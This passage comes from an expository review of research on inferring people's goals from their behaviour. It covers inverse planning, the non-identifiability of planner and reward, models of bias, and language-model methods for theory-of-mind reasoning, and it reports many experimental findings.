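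Banerjee and colleagues also tested the method on more realistic roads, using ten scenes from recordings published by Waymo, the driverless-car company. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths, but the drivers studied were 215 versions of a trained driving program, each with its own habits of attending to vehicles depending on how they were moving. Each driver attended to only one other vehicle at a time and used the same mental representation for the whole scene. The method reliably recovered the drivers' habits from 80 drives each, equivalent to 12 minutes on the road. This shows that the method can handle real road layouts, but the simulated drivers were exactly the kind it assumes, and the researchers name tests on human behaviour as an important next step.

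The method also assumed that the driver's rewards were known. That may be reasonable on a motorway, where nearly everyone wants to arrive without crashing, but an assistant in a kitchen is usually trying to find out what the person's goal is.

### People who are still learning

These models all treat a person's limitation as fixed or as following a fixed rule. But someone new to a task gets better at it while the observer watches, and their early actions may reveal little about what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of a film service whose user tries many genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. The paper is purely mathematical, with no participants or simulations. It analyzes what the service could learn in principle if it sees what the user picks but never how much they enjoyed it.

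The answer depends on how the user learns. In one version, the service can assume only that the user's average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The service can then do well with a very crude rule, treating the user's last choice as their favourite. Over T choices, its total shortfall is at most 1 more than the user's own. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee more than this. The service can learn what the user likes best but may never learn by how much, because someone who slightly prefers thrillers and someone who strongly prefers them can both end up watching nothing else.

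In the other version, the user follows the softmax choice rule, and their estimate of how good each genre is gets closer and closer to the truth. Now the service can recover the size of the preferences too, up to a constant, simply by counting. If the user picks thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, the difference in value is

ln(0.73 / 0.27) / β,

or about 1 when β is 1. The continuing "mistakes" are what make this possible, because they become rarer as the difference grows. A service that has to decide whether to recommend a thriller that costs more than a comedy needs this number. It can get it only if it already knows β: with β = 2, the same choices would mean a difference of one half.

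## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

The film service could work out how strongly its user preferred thrillers only if it already knew β. An observer who knows nothing about how people plan can't even tell whether the user likes thrillers or hates them.

### One policy, several explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by two unknowns, a reward R and a planner p. The reward is what the person wants. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses, and it turns any reward into a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The observer sees only the policy π. A planner and a reward explain it if p(R) = π.

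Suppose that the user watches a thriller every evening. Each of these pairs explains the choice:

| Planner | Reward for a thriller | Reward for anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: picks a thriller whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

A service that believed the second row would try to help by hiding the thrillers. The argument that behaviour can't rule this row out goes as follows:

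1. The observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. No real observer knows this much, so the argument doesn't depend on a shortage of data.
2. The observer assumes nothing about the planner. Every possible reward then fits, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy anyway.
3. The observer therefore can't exclude any reward. Whatever an assistant does, under some reward its shortfall from the best result is at least half the largest shortfall possible.
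4. Preferring the simplest explanation, which is the usual way out of such problems, doesn't single out the right pair.

Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder than the one between planner and reward, which can remain however many environments the observer sees. Doubling every reward, for example, is harmless because it changes neither the best behaviour nor the order of the person's preferences. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has watched an optimal planner in enough different environments.

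The first three steps are hard to dispute, and the proof of the second takes one line. The fourth step is the most interesting.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. If a program generates a planner and a reward that together explain the behaviour, adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward makes it generate the behaviour itself. The shortest program for any such pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.

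All three pairs in the table come close to that minimum. The pair with the indifferent planner consists of the behaviour and a reward of zero. The pair with the rational planner needs only a reward of 1 for whatever the behaviour prescribes and a short routine that finds the largest reward. Neither pair contains any information about the person beyond their behaviour.

A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to describe how each bias works. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what they will pay for something. A complete account would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree across cultures about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their own minds about it, so a sensible explanation includes choices that the behaviour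 doesn't determine. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every additional bit, so a sensible explanation only 20 bits longer than a silly one starts out about a million times less probable.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the claim about longer programs but do not prove it. Even if it were false, simplicity would not be enough to tell a person's true reward from its exact opposite. If we put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward in the sensible pair, the signs cancel and the behaviour stays the same. This adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the two rewards are about equally simple.

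The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and the sensible pair could have the shortest program in a language designed for that purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as adding a minus sign, have short programs. This seems fair, because a language that favoured the sensible pair would just indirectly build in an assumption about people.

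### Adding an assumption

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs. The infants who expected a ball to take the direct path seem to have been using an assumption of this kind.

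The weak assumption that people tend to get what they want more often than they would by acting at random is enough to rule out both the anti-rational and indifferent planners. The softmax choice rule makes this assumption by requiring β to be positive. In a single choice, a negative β with the sign of every value reversed would give the same probabilities.

Psychologists have measured many biases, but their measurements cannot replace such assumptions with facts because they rest on assumptions of the same kind. Huys and colleagues could describe pruning as costly only because they assumed that players wanted to win money. That assumption is hardly controversial in a laboratory game, but it is much less clear what to assume about someone who smokes every day and says they wish they didn't. Psychology can still greatly narrow down the possible planners, as long as the observer accepts the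 psychologists' assumptions about their participants' goals.

In theory, asking people what they want has the same problem. A policy covers everything a person does, including what they say, so the indifferent planner could also say "I love thrillers". The sentence is evidence only if people usually describe their wishes truthfully. In practice, that assumption is far easier to accept than a detailed model of someone's planning, so asking them can settle many cases that their actions leave ambiguous.

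One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples concerns evidence about a person's internal reasoning. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. This is the right move if she wants money and judges from the cards that Bob will probably lose. It is also the right move if she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and judges from his manner that he will win, although the two rewards are exact opposites. An observer could distinguish these explanations by seeing whether her reasoning used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if the observer knew what each part of her reasoning represented.

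Using several kinds of evidence also protects against errors in how an observer interprets any one of them. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) combined simulated demonstrations of a task with ratings, comparisons between attempts, and signals to stop. They then made one source noisier than the model assumed, or changed how readily the simulated supervisor gave the stop signal. The combined method kept at least 90% of its performance when the ratings, comparisons or stop signals were faulty. With faulty demonstrations, it kept only 38% in one grid world and 50% in another, compared with 19% and 10% when using those demonstrations alone. All the data and errors were synthetic, but the test suggests that other evidence doesn't fully make up for a wrong model of how people act.

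### Learning the planner from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A model that attributes the delay to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

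Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from behaviour with a neural network, so that nobody would have to choose a bias in advance. Because of the impossibility result, they still had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they also assumed that the observer knew the true rewards for some of the tasks. In the other, they also assumed that the person was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

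The test used 8,000 tasks on random grids and 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, each with and without softmax noise. The score measured how much of the maximum reward an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward. The network averaged 90% when it learned with some known rewards and about 86% when it learned from a near-optimal start. It scored 80% under an assumption of softmax noise and 67% under an assumption of perfect planning.

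Shah and colleagues nevertheless called their findings mixed, because the network planned poorly. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm scored 98%, against 86–87% for the two learning methods. The learning methods compare more favourably across all 12 demonstrators, where the exact algorithm averaged 72% because it scored 9% with two of the noisy ones. Exact planning was better only when its assumption about noise was roughly right.

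The same experiments contain a warning for anyone who judges a human model by its predictions. The researchers moved the walls and tested how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next move. For the optimal demonstrator:

| Method | Share of maximum reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a near-optimal start | 86–89% | 63–64% |
| Network without that start, planner and rewards learned together | 3% | 72% |
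| Exact planning algorithm | 98% | 26% |

Several moves are often equally good, which lowers every method's prediction score. But the method that predicted moves best had learned almost nothing useful about what the demonstrator wanted. It had found one of the many pairs of planner and goals that fit the behaviour, and nothing had favoured the right pair. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has identified someone's goals, especially if its planner could take any form.

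### When mistakes are informative

An observer with the right model of a person's mistakes can sometimes learn more from those mistakes than from perfect behaviour. The film service, for example, could learn how strong its user's preferences were only from the user's softmax mistakes.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) looked for this effect in other biases. They simulated each bias by changing one part of an ideal planner's calculation. For example, one simulated person overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and another looked only a few steps ahead. In 20 small random tasks with 64 possible rewards, an observer who knew the exact bias inferred the reward from 30 steps of behaviour. For seven of the eight kinds of bias, some strength of the bias made the inference more accurate than it was for a rational planner. The exception was a distorted perception of gains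 and losses.

In a simulated driving task, an observer tried to infer which of four rewards a driver had. The rewards put different weights on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged if speed mattered little, but left the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. The observer typically gave the true reward a probability of about 0.50 for the three-step driver and 0.25, no better than guessing, for the seven-step driver.

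These gains disappear if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues treated every biased person as merely noisy, the inference was sometimes worse than not watching. The same thing happens in the corridor example if the person is short-sighted and wants goal B. An observer who ignored the person's step would give B a probability of 0.5, while one who assumed full planning gave it 0.09.

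An imperfect model can still avoid this. In many cases, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength gave much better results than assuming noise. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed limit on planning depth and a steep discount on later rewards, did less damage than ignoring short-sightedness. But approximate models mostly just avoid harm. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one takes a precise model of the bias. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they did not test this with anyone.

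### How far a small error can spread

A human model will always be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much a given error in the model can distort the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that one can construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They checked their results in control tasks with simulated and human data.

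A single choice shows how both answers can be true. If a person picks option A with probability p, an observer who assumes softmax with β = 1 infers that A is worth ln(p / (1 − p)) more than B. Suppose that a slight bias, which the observer doesn't know about, raises p by 0.9 percentage points:

| Choice of A without the bias | Choice of A with the bias | Change in the inferred difference |
|---|---|---|
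| 50% | 50.9% | 0.04 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 2.31 |

The bias changes behaviour equally in both rows, but its effect on the inferred reward is about 64 times larger in the second. As p approaches 100%, the effect grows without limit.

The error stays bounded if, in the assumed model, a change in reward always produces a large enough change in behaviour. Let c be the smallest change in behaviour that the model predicts per unit of change in reward. If the person's real behaviour differs from the model's prediction by at most ε, and the observer picks the reward that reproduces the real behaviour exactly, then

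error in reward ≤ ε / c.

Halving the error in the model halves this bound. The bound is useless when c is close to zero, which happens when people would act almost identically under quite different rewards. With the softmax rule, c stays well above zero as long as the person picks each option fairly often. With a perfectly rational planner, c can be zero, because the planner's behaviour often stays the same when the reward changes.

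An assistant doesn't always need a bound on the size of an error, since some errors leave its decisions unchanged. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate set out to find exactly which mismatches each of the usual human models can tolerate. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a wide class of models, including perfect planning, the softmax rule and a method related to maximum entropy.

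The softmax rule implies one such condition. An observer who assumes the rule will judge the action a person takes most often to be the best one. The observer therefore identifies the best action in each situation whenever the person takes it more often than any other, however wrong the rule's exact probabilities are. An observer who has only the value of β wrong will still identify the best action. The condition does not hold for the short-sighted people in the corridor example, because 56% of those who want B take the corridor with the locked door.

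This condition ensures only that the best action is chosen in the same situations, which isn't enough when an assistant has to trade one preference off against another. Suppose that A is worth 1 more than B to a person, and C is worth 2 more than D. The person picks A over B 90% of the time and C over D 80% of the time. With β = 1, the observer infers differences of 2.2 and 1.4, so it gets both preferences right but their relative sizes wrong. An assistant that uses these estimates to choose between providing A and D or B and C will provide A and D, although the person would be better off with B and C.

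An observer can also misjudge a person who makes no mistakes. Someone who values a reward 20% less for each step of delay will take a reward of 5 now over a reward of 8 three steps away, because 8 · 0.8³ is only about 4.1. An observer who assumes that delay doesn't matter will conclude that the nearer reward is the larger one, and adjusting β won't correct the error.

### Choosing the situation

If different explanations predict the same behaviour in one setting, the observer can look for a setting where their predictions differ. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* applies this idea to limits on planning depth and memory, which are easy to confuse. A player who stops exploring a branch may be unable to plan further ahead, or may have forgotten what they found earlier.

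The researchers simulated players of a game much like the one with the spider, on branching trees of different sizes, where each click lost the player one point. The simulated players planned one, two or three steps ahead and remembered either the last two or the last five values they had seen. For each tree size, the researchers calculated the expected information gain, which is how much watching someone play should reduce the observer's uncertainty about these limits.

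| Levels in the tree | How often the observer identified both limits |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 88% |

Guessing among the six possible combinations would be right 17% of the time, so the smallest tree revealed nothing. The five-level tree was also the most informative overall, but trees with three or four levels yielded more information per click, which would matter if real players had little time. A neural network trained to speed up the calculation ranked the trees correctly, but it identified both limits in the five-level tree only 46% of the time.

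Choosing the largest tree gave the same ranking as the full calculation, so this test doesn't show that the full calculation is worth doing. The players were all simulated, and they planned and forgot exactly as the observer's model assumed. The observer also knew the value of every reward. The method can separate one cognitive limit from another under those conditions, but it wasn't designed to find out what someone wants.

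### Asking about what the behaviour left open

Two studies by the same group at MIT let a robot request the missing information. Suppose that someone teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee, and that the cup passes sometimes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature of the task its own rationality parameter:

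P(movement) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ).

Here φᵢ measures a feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop. θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how reliably they attend to it. The formula contains only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ, so we can't tell from demonstrations whether a person didn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it. This is a small version of the problem with planners and rewards.

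A language model first removes features that are probably irrelevant to the task. The robot then looks for remaining features that vary widely between demonstrations, names the uncertain feature, and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. When it learns from these, it assumes a high β for the named feature and a low β for the others.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Each gave three new demonstrations in each of two tasks, under three conditions: after the robot had named the feature, after it had shown what it would currently do, and with no guidance. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best movements. The other two conditions made it worse, by 0.016 and 0.018.

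Most of this difference came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same assumption about attention in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. When they dropped the assumption, the demonstrations given after naming the feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. People did relax their control of the other features when the robot named one, but the main benefit of naming it was that the robot had better grounds for its assumption about what they were attending to. Participants found the task no less demanding when the robot named the feature, and only five of the 12 preferred that condition.

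The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements. The robot kept what it had learned about features the person had demonstrated well and discarded its estimates for the rest, so its questions focused on the uncertain features. In simulations, this gave results 13.0% better than standard questioning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest advantage in any single setting was 30.8%, after four questions.

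Another 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. Discarding the unreliable estimates significantly improved the learned reward, as did telling people which feature to focus on. Doing both helped more than the sum of the separate effects. People found the questions easier and less demanding when they knew what to focus on, though they did not significantly prefer those conditions.

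In both user studies, the researchers told participants what the robot should care about, and the robot always had the correct uncertain feature. Supplying the goals let the researchers score the results, but it also meant that neither study tested whether the robot could discover participants' own preferences. In simulations of the second method, when only one feature was uncertain, focused questions helped at first and then made the results worse, because the answers contained nothing about how to balance that feature against the rest. One participant similarly wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

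## Using language models to propose and test goals

The robots that asked about the laptop chose from a list of features that the researchers wrote, just as earlier observers chose among a few gems or food trucks. Such lists become long once a task resembles ordinary life. Nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words, and inverse planning needs a separate plan for each word. An observer in a kitchen needs a way to propose the few goals worth testing.

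Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, are good at suggesting goals a person might have. They can also describe how a kitchen works, which a programmer would otherwise have to write out by hand. Judging which goal best explains the person's actions is a separate task, because Bayes' rule requires a set of possible goals before anyone can calculate how probable the actions would be under each. The methods below differ mainly in how much of this judgment they leave to the language model.

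### Translating a story into a planning problem

In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) used a language model only to translate text into code. The input is a short text about a game show in which Alice is trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy. It describes where the trophies are, which keys open which doors, and what Alice has done so far. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 translates each sentence, guided by two or three worked examples. The program rejects code that doesn't run and draws a map that fits the description. It then does ordinary inverse planning with the softmax choice rule.

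The researchers asked 46 people to rate how likely each trophy was in 18 such stories. NIPE's posteriors correlated with the average ratings at 0.93. When asked for ratings directly, GPT-4 reached 0.66 and GPT-3.5 only 0.10, even though GPT-3.5 was good enough to serve as NIPE's translator.

GPT-4 did worst when the rules were unusual. In stories where a key opened only doors of a *different* colour, its ratings had almost no relation to people's. It also had trouble with simple walks. In one story, the silver trophy is three steps south of Alice and the bronze is five. She walks four steps south, which leaves her one step from each, so only her path indicates which one she wants. People and NIPE chose bronze because she had walked past the silver, but both language models favoured silver.

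The comparison was somewhat unfair to the language models, which had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. NIPE still depended on a list of possible goals, because every story named the three trophies.

### Thinking of the right word

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, dealt with the list itself. Their participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and could guess any English word of three to eight letters. The model's proposals come from simple statistics about which letters tend to follow which, not from a large language model, but the division of labour is the same. After every move, the model does the following:

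1. It looks at the partly built words and proposes a few ways to complete them.
2. For each proposed word, a planner with a limited budget estimates how probable the observed moves would be if that word were the goal.
3. It multiplies this by the word's prior probability, then divides by the chance that step 1 would have proposed the word. Without the division, a word that comes to mind easily would get credit twice.
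4. It keeps a few words, favouring those with high weights, and carries them forward to the next move.

Suppose the blocks already spell "ink", which suggests "pink". The player then puts the T on top of the P. The letters still suggest "pink", but someone trying to spell it would have no reason to bury the P, so the planner makes "pink" much less probable as the goal.

A hundred people took part, and each of the 16 scenarios had 50 observers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much the model's guesses overlapped with people's, where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.35 when it tracked only two possible words at a time. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and the proposals without a planner scored 0.30 to 0.32. The guesses of two halves of the human group overlapped by only 0.44, so there was limited room for improvement. Still, the differences between the scores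 are small, and the researchers had tuned the models' settings on the same responses.

Scenarios designed to distinguish between the models are more informative. When the player's moves would have been irrational if a tempting guess were right, people and the combined model were considerably more accurate than the proposals alone, which suggests that people use something like inverse planning here. In another scenario the word was "chump", and the early moves hinted at "jump" and "hump". Most people missed "chump" until the last move, and so did the two-word model, although exact inference had already given it a fair probability. An observer can correctly weigh every goal they have thought of and still fail because they never thought of the right one.

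The combined model was also much faster than exact inference:

| Method | Seconds per move | Average probability given to the true word |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals alone, two words | 0.0004 | 0.145 |
| Proposals and planner, two words | 0.08 | 0.177 |
| Proposals and planner, 50 words | 0.95 | 0.178 |
| Planner, every possible word | 7.31 | 0.153 |

The probability given to the true word varied much more from run to run with two words (a standard deviation of 0.22) than with 50 (0.05), which the averages don't show. For an assistant that acts on a single run, the greater consistency would be worth the extra second that 50 words take.

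### Letting the language model do the scoring

A planner can score moves in a block game because the rules are simple enough to write down, but few everyday situations have such rules. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes a story, or a written account of a video, and answers a question about what someone believes, wants or will do. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o for nearly every step, including estimating how probable an action would be. Only the structure of the calculation still comes from inverse planning.

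In one of their examples, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them into a bouquet. Does she believe that they are fresh? AutoToM first builds the smallest model that might answer the question, with the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. This gives each answer a probability of 0.50. The program then rates the model by

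U = −H − α · n,

where H is the uncertainty of the answer (entropy, which is 0 for a certain answer and 0.693 for an even split between two), n is the number of mental variables, and α is a small penalty for each. Here U is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, which falls below the threshold of −0.693. The program therefore adds Kavya's goal and her action, so that her decision to use the roses counts as evidence about her belief. If the answer had remained uncertain, it could have brought in earlier events too.

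This rule rewards certainty and not accuracy. If a small model gives a confident wrong answer, the search stops there.

Over five question-answering tests, AutoToM averaged 80.9%, against 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 65.8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. When Zhang and colleagues chose its variables by hand, the average rose only to 82.7%. The gains over GPT-4o alone varied widely between tests. On MMToM-QA, a test about people searching for objects in a simulated home, the score rose from 44.0% to 75.5%. On BigToM, the source of the Kavya story, it rose from 82.4% to 86.9%, and Gemini 2.0 Pro reached 86.3% without AutoToM. AutoToM also has to call the language model several times for each question. It discards unlikely hypotheses early, and without that step it used 53% more tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes) for about the same accuracy.

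The comparison left out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) included several. Its method, thought-tracing, resembles Sequential Inverse Plan Search, but the particles are hypotheses written in English. The method takes a text and a character's name, but not the question to be answered about the text. A language model works out what the character noticed and writes four hypotheses about their thoughts. After each action, it rates how likely the action would be under each hypothesis, using six options from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". Finally, the method adds a summary of the character's thoughts to the text, and a language model uses the annotated text to answer the question.

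Thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's score on a test of true and false beliefs from 59.5% to 76.0%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 73.0% at best, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.3%. The reasoning models performed unevenly across the two kinds of question. At its highest effort setting, o1 got 97% of the false-belief questions right but only 49% of the true-belief ones, which are supposed to be easier.

GPT-4o's score on this test fell by 16.2 points when Kim and colleagues removed the step that works out what the character noticed. It fell by only 4.2 points when they stopped weighting hypotheses by the character's actions, which is the part that resembles inverse planning. Most of the benefit seems to have come from keeping track of what the character could see.

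Thought-tracing did not help with questions about goals. Kim and colleagues tested it on 200 questions from MMToM-QA, with the names of rooms and objects replaced by letters. By itself, it lowered the goal scores of all four language models they tried. GPT-4o fell from 39.8% to 37.8%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 fell from 42.9% to 27.6%. Each question offers two answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score this far below chance suggests a systematic mistake. The researchers found that when a person repeatedly came across an object without taking it, the language models tended to suggest that the person wanted that object. A planner would infer the opposite, since someone who wanted the object would have picked it up. When asked directly, o1 scored 60.2%.

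*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* tries to correct the scoring through training. A small language model learns from 1,000 simulated household videos what people with a known goal and belief do next. Its training then adjusts the predictions of a much larger one, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters:

P(action) ∝ P_large(action) · P_trained(action) / P_untrained(action).

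The last two terms are the small model's predictions after and before training. If training doubled the small model's probability of opening the fridge, the formula also doubles the large model's probability before rescaling.

On the text version of MMToM-QA's goal questions, this method scored 72.9%, close to people's 74.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.4% and OpenAI's o3-mini 46.8%, but they lacked the method's advantage of training on videos from the same household simulator as the test. In the version with video and text, the same Bayesian calculation scored 77.1% on goals with the small model's adjustment to the large model, and 60.0% with the large model alone. A good deal of the lead therefore comes from training on how these simulated people behave rather than from Bayes' rule. The small model's training also carried over to new settings, such as a medieval castle and outer space, where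 the goal scores stayed at 75–76%.

### Writing a world for the planner

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* returns to an explicit planner and extends the approach of NIPE to pictures. Its method, LIRAS, takes written instructions, a series of images and a question. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, cheap model for its time, writes code for the rules of the environment. It then describes the person, including their possible goals, beliefs and costs, and reads the images one grid square at a time. An extended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search does the inference.

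The researchers compared the results with human judgments on the food-truck task, a task about an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain, and five versions of the game with keys, doors and gems. They also gave the same material directly to several language models, the strongest being OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The table gives correlations with people's average judgments.

| What people judged | LIRAS | o3 asked directly |
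|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Gems: one key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Gems: each door needs two keys | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gems: keys can be reused | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Gems: keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Gems: two players cooperate | 0.78 | 0.81 |

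LIRAS was well ahead on four of the nine measures. Where o3 was ahead, the margins were small enough to be due to chance. In the gem games, the responses of two halves of the human group correlated at 0.73 to 0.80, so no method could have done much better than LIRAS.

o3 fell short in the version with reusable keys. In one example, a player walks towards a blue key near gem B. If each key works only once, this suggests the player wants B, because someone after another gem would have gone for closer keys. But if one key opens every blue door, the same key is just as useful for reaching gem A. People and LIRAS changed their judgments when given the new rule, but the language models asked directly still chose B.

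To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the finished code and asked it to answer the questions itself. Its correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, so the planner was essential for this model. They did not run this test with o3, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger language model would still need a planner if it had an accurate description of the situation.

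Writing the model automatically may also make it somewhat less accurate. On the food-truck story, LIRAS did about as well on beliefs as the model that Baker and colleagues had built by hand (0.80 against 0.78), but worse on desires (0.75 against 0.91). However, LIRAS was tested on 78 versions of the story and the handmade model on 73, apparently because LIRAS's test included the five that Baker and colleagues had left out.

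LIRAS needs more help than a person would. It had to be given the size of the grid, every permitted action, and rules that people take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building. The language model sometimes wrote faulty code, so LIRAS had it generate new versions until one ran. The inference then ran on an ordinary PC. AutoToM was also tested on these tasks, but it did not work because the language models could not describe the images accurately enough in words.

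### Inferring a task well enough to repeat it

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) sets a harder test, in which a robot has to act on the goal it infers. A person guides a robot arm through a tidying task one to three times. The robot must then do the same task with different objects in a different arrangement, so copying the movements won't work. It has to infer the aim, such as putting the utensils in the pot upright and in order of size.

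A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposes several explanations of a demonstration as short Python programs. Each program takes any scene as input and returns its goals, their order, and any constraints. A robot planner scores the programs against the demonstration, and the model uses the scores and error reports to write better ones. In a new scene, the robot runs the best program and plans its own movements.

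The scoring takes three things into account:

- The demonstration has to satisfy the program's goals and constraints. If it doesn't, the program gets a probability of zero.
- The planner looks for other ways in which the person could have reached the same goal. A detour suggests an intermediate aim only if a more direct way was available.
- A more specific explanation scores higher if what it requires would rarely happen by accident. Suppose that someone moves a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright throughout, and that only one in 20 of the easy ways to move it would have done so. "Put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright" then makes the demonstration 20 times as probable as "put the mug on the coaster".

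The method uses the softmax rule twice, with one rationality parameter for the choice of strategy and another for the movements. It can therefore describe someone who chooses a sensible plan and carries it out clumsily.

In a simulated two-dimensional world, programs inferred from three demonstrations of spatial tasks succeeded in 59% of new scenes, compared with 22% when the language model worked without the planner's scores. For tasks that also involved conditions or counting, the success rates were 24% and 14%. People who watched the same demonstrations described the task correctly more often than the system did with its first guess, but the system matched their accuracy when the researchers counted its best five guesses.

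In an experiment with a real robot arm and four long tasks, the system found the right program for three tasks after one demonstration. After three demonstrations, its plans achieved the person's aim in 57% of new scenes. Without the planner's scores, the figure was 10%, and none of the programs was right. Zandonati and colleagues elsewhere report a gain of 28 percentage points over planning with a vision-language model, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The success rates come from testing the plans in digital reconstructions of the scenes. When the physical arm carried out the plans, it sometimes missed or dropped objects.

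This kind of scoring takes a lot of computation because it needs a large sample of movements for every plan, including plans that the person didn't choose. An ordinary robot planner can stop as soon as it finds one workable movement. The researchers generate the samples in parallel on graphics processors and reuse them when two programs lead to the same goal. The programs are open-ended, but they have to describe tasks that consist of picking up, moving and placing things, because the planner can't do anything else.

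### How rational language models take people to be

A language model's estimate of how likely a person is to take an action depends on the model's assumptions about people. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Ryan Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested these assumptions by comparing answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 with a large set of human choices between gambles. The models' answers followed the rule of taking the option with the highest expected value more closely than people's real choices did, both when the models predicted people's choices and when they simulated them.

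The same language models' inferences from people's choices correlated strongly with the inferences people draw. This fits the naïve utility calculus, since people also treat one another as more rational than they are. NIPE, LIRAS and the word-guessing model are all scored on how well they agree with human observers, so they may also overestimate how rational people are.

An observer who overestimates people's rationality draws overly strong conclusions from each action, as the grid example showed. An explicit planner can make the same mistake, but an engineer can see and change its β, or replace it with a planning budget. In AutoToM and thought-tracing, the assumption about rationality is implicit in the language model. Training on records of people's actual choices, as with the language model Centaur, is one possible remedy. The five models in the 2024 study have all had several successors,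 and choices between gambles may be a poor guide to how a language model expects someone to behave in a kitchen.

### A planner or a direct answer

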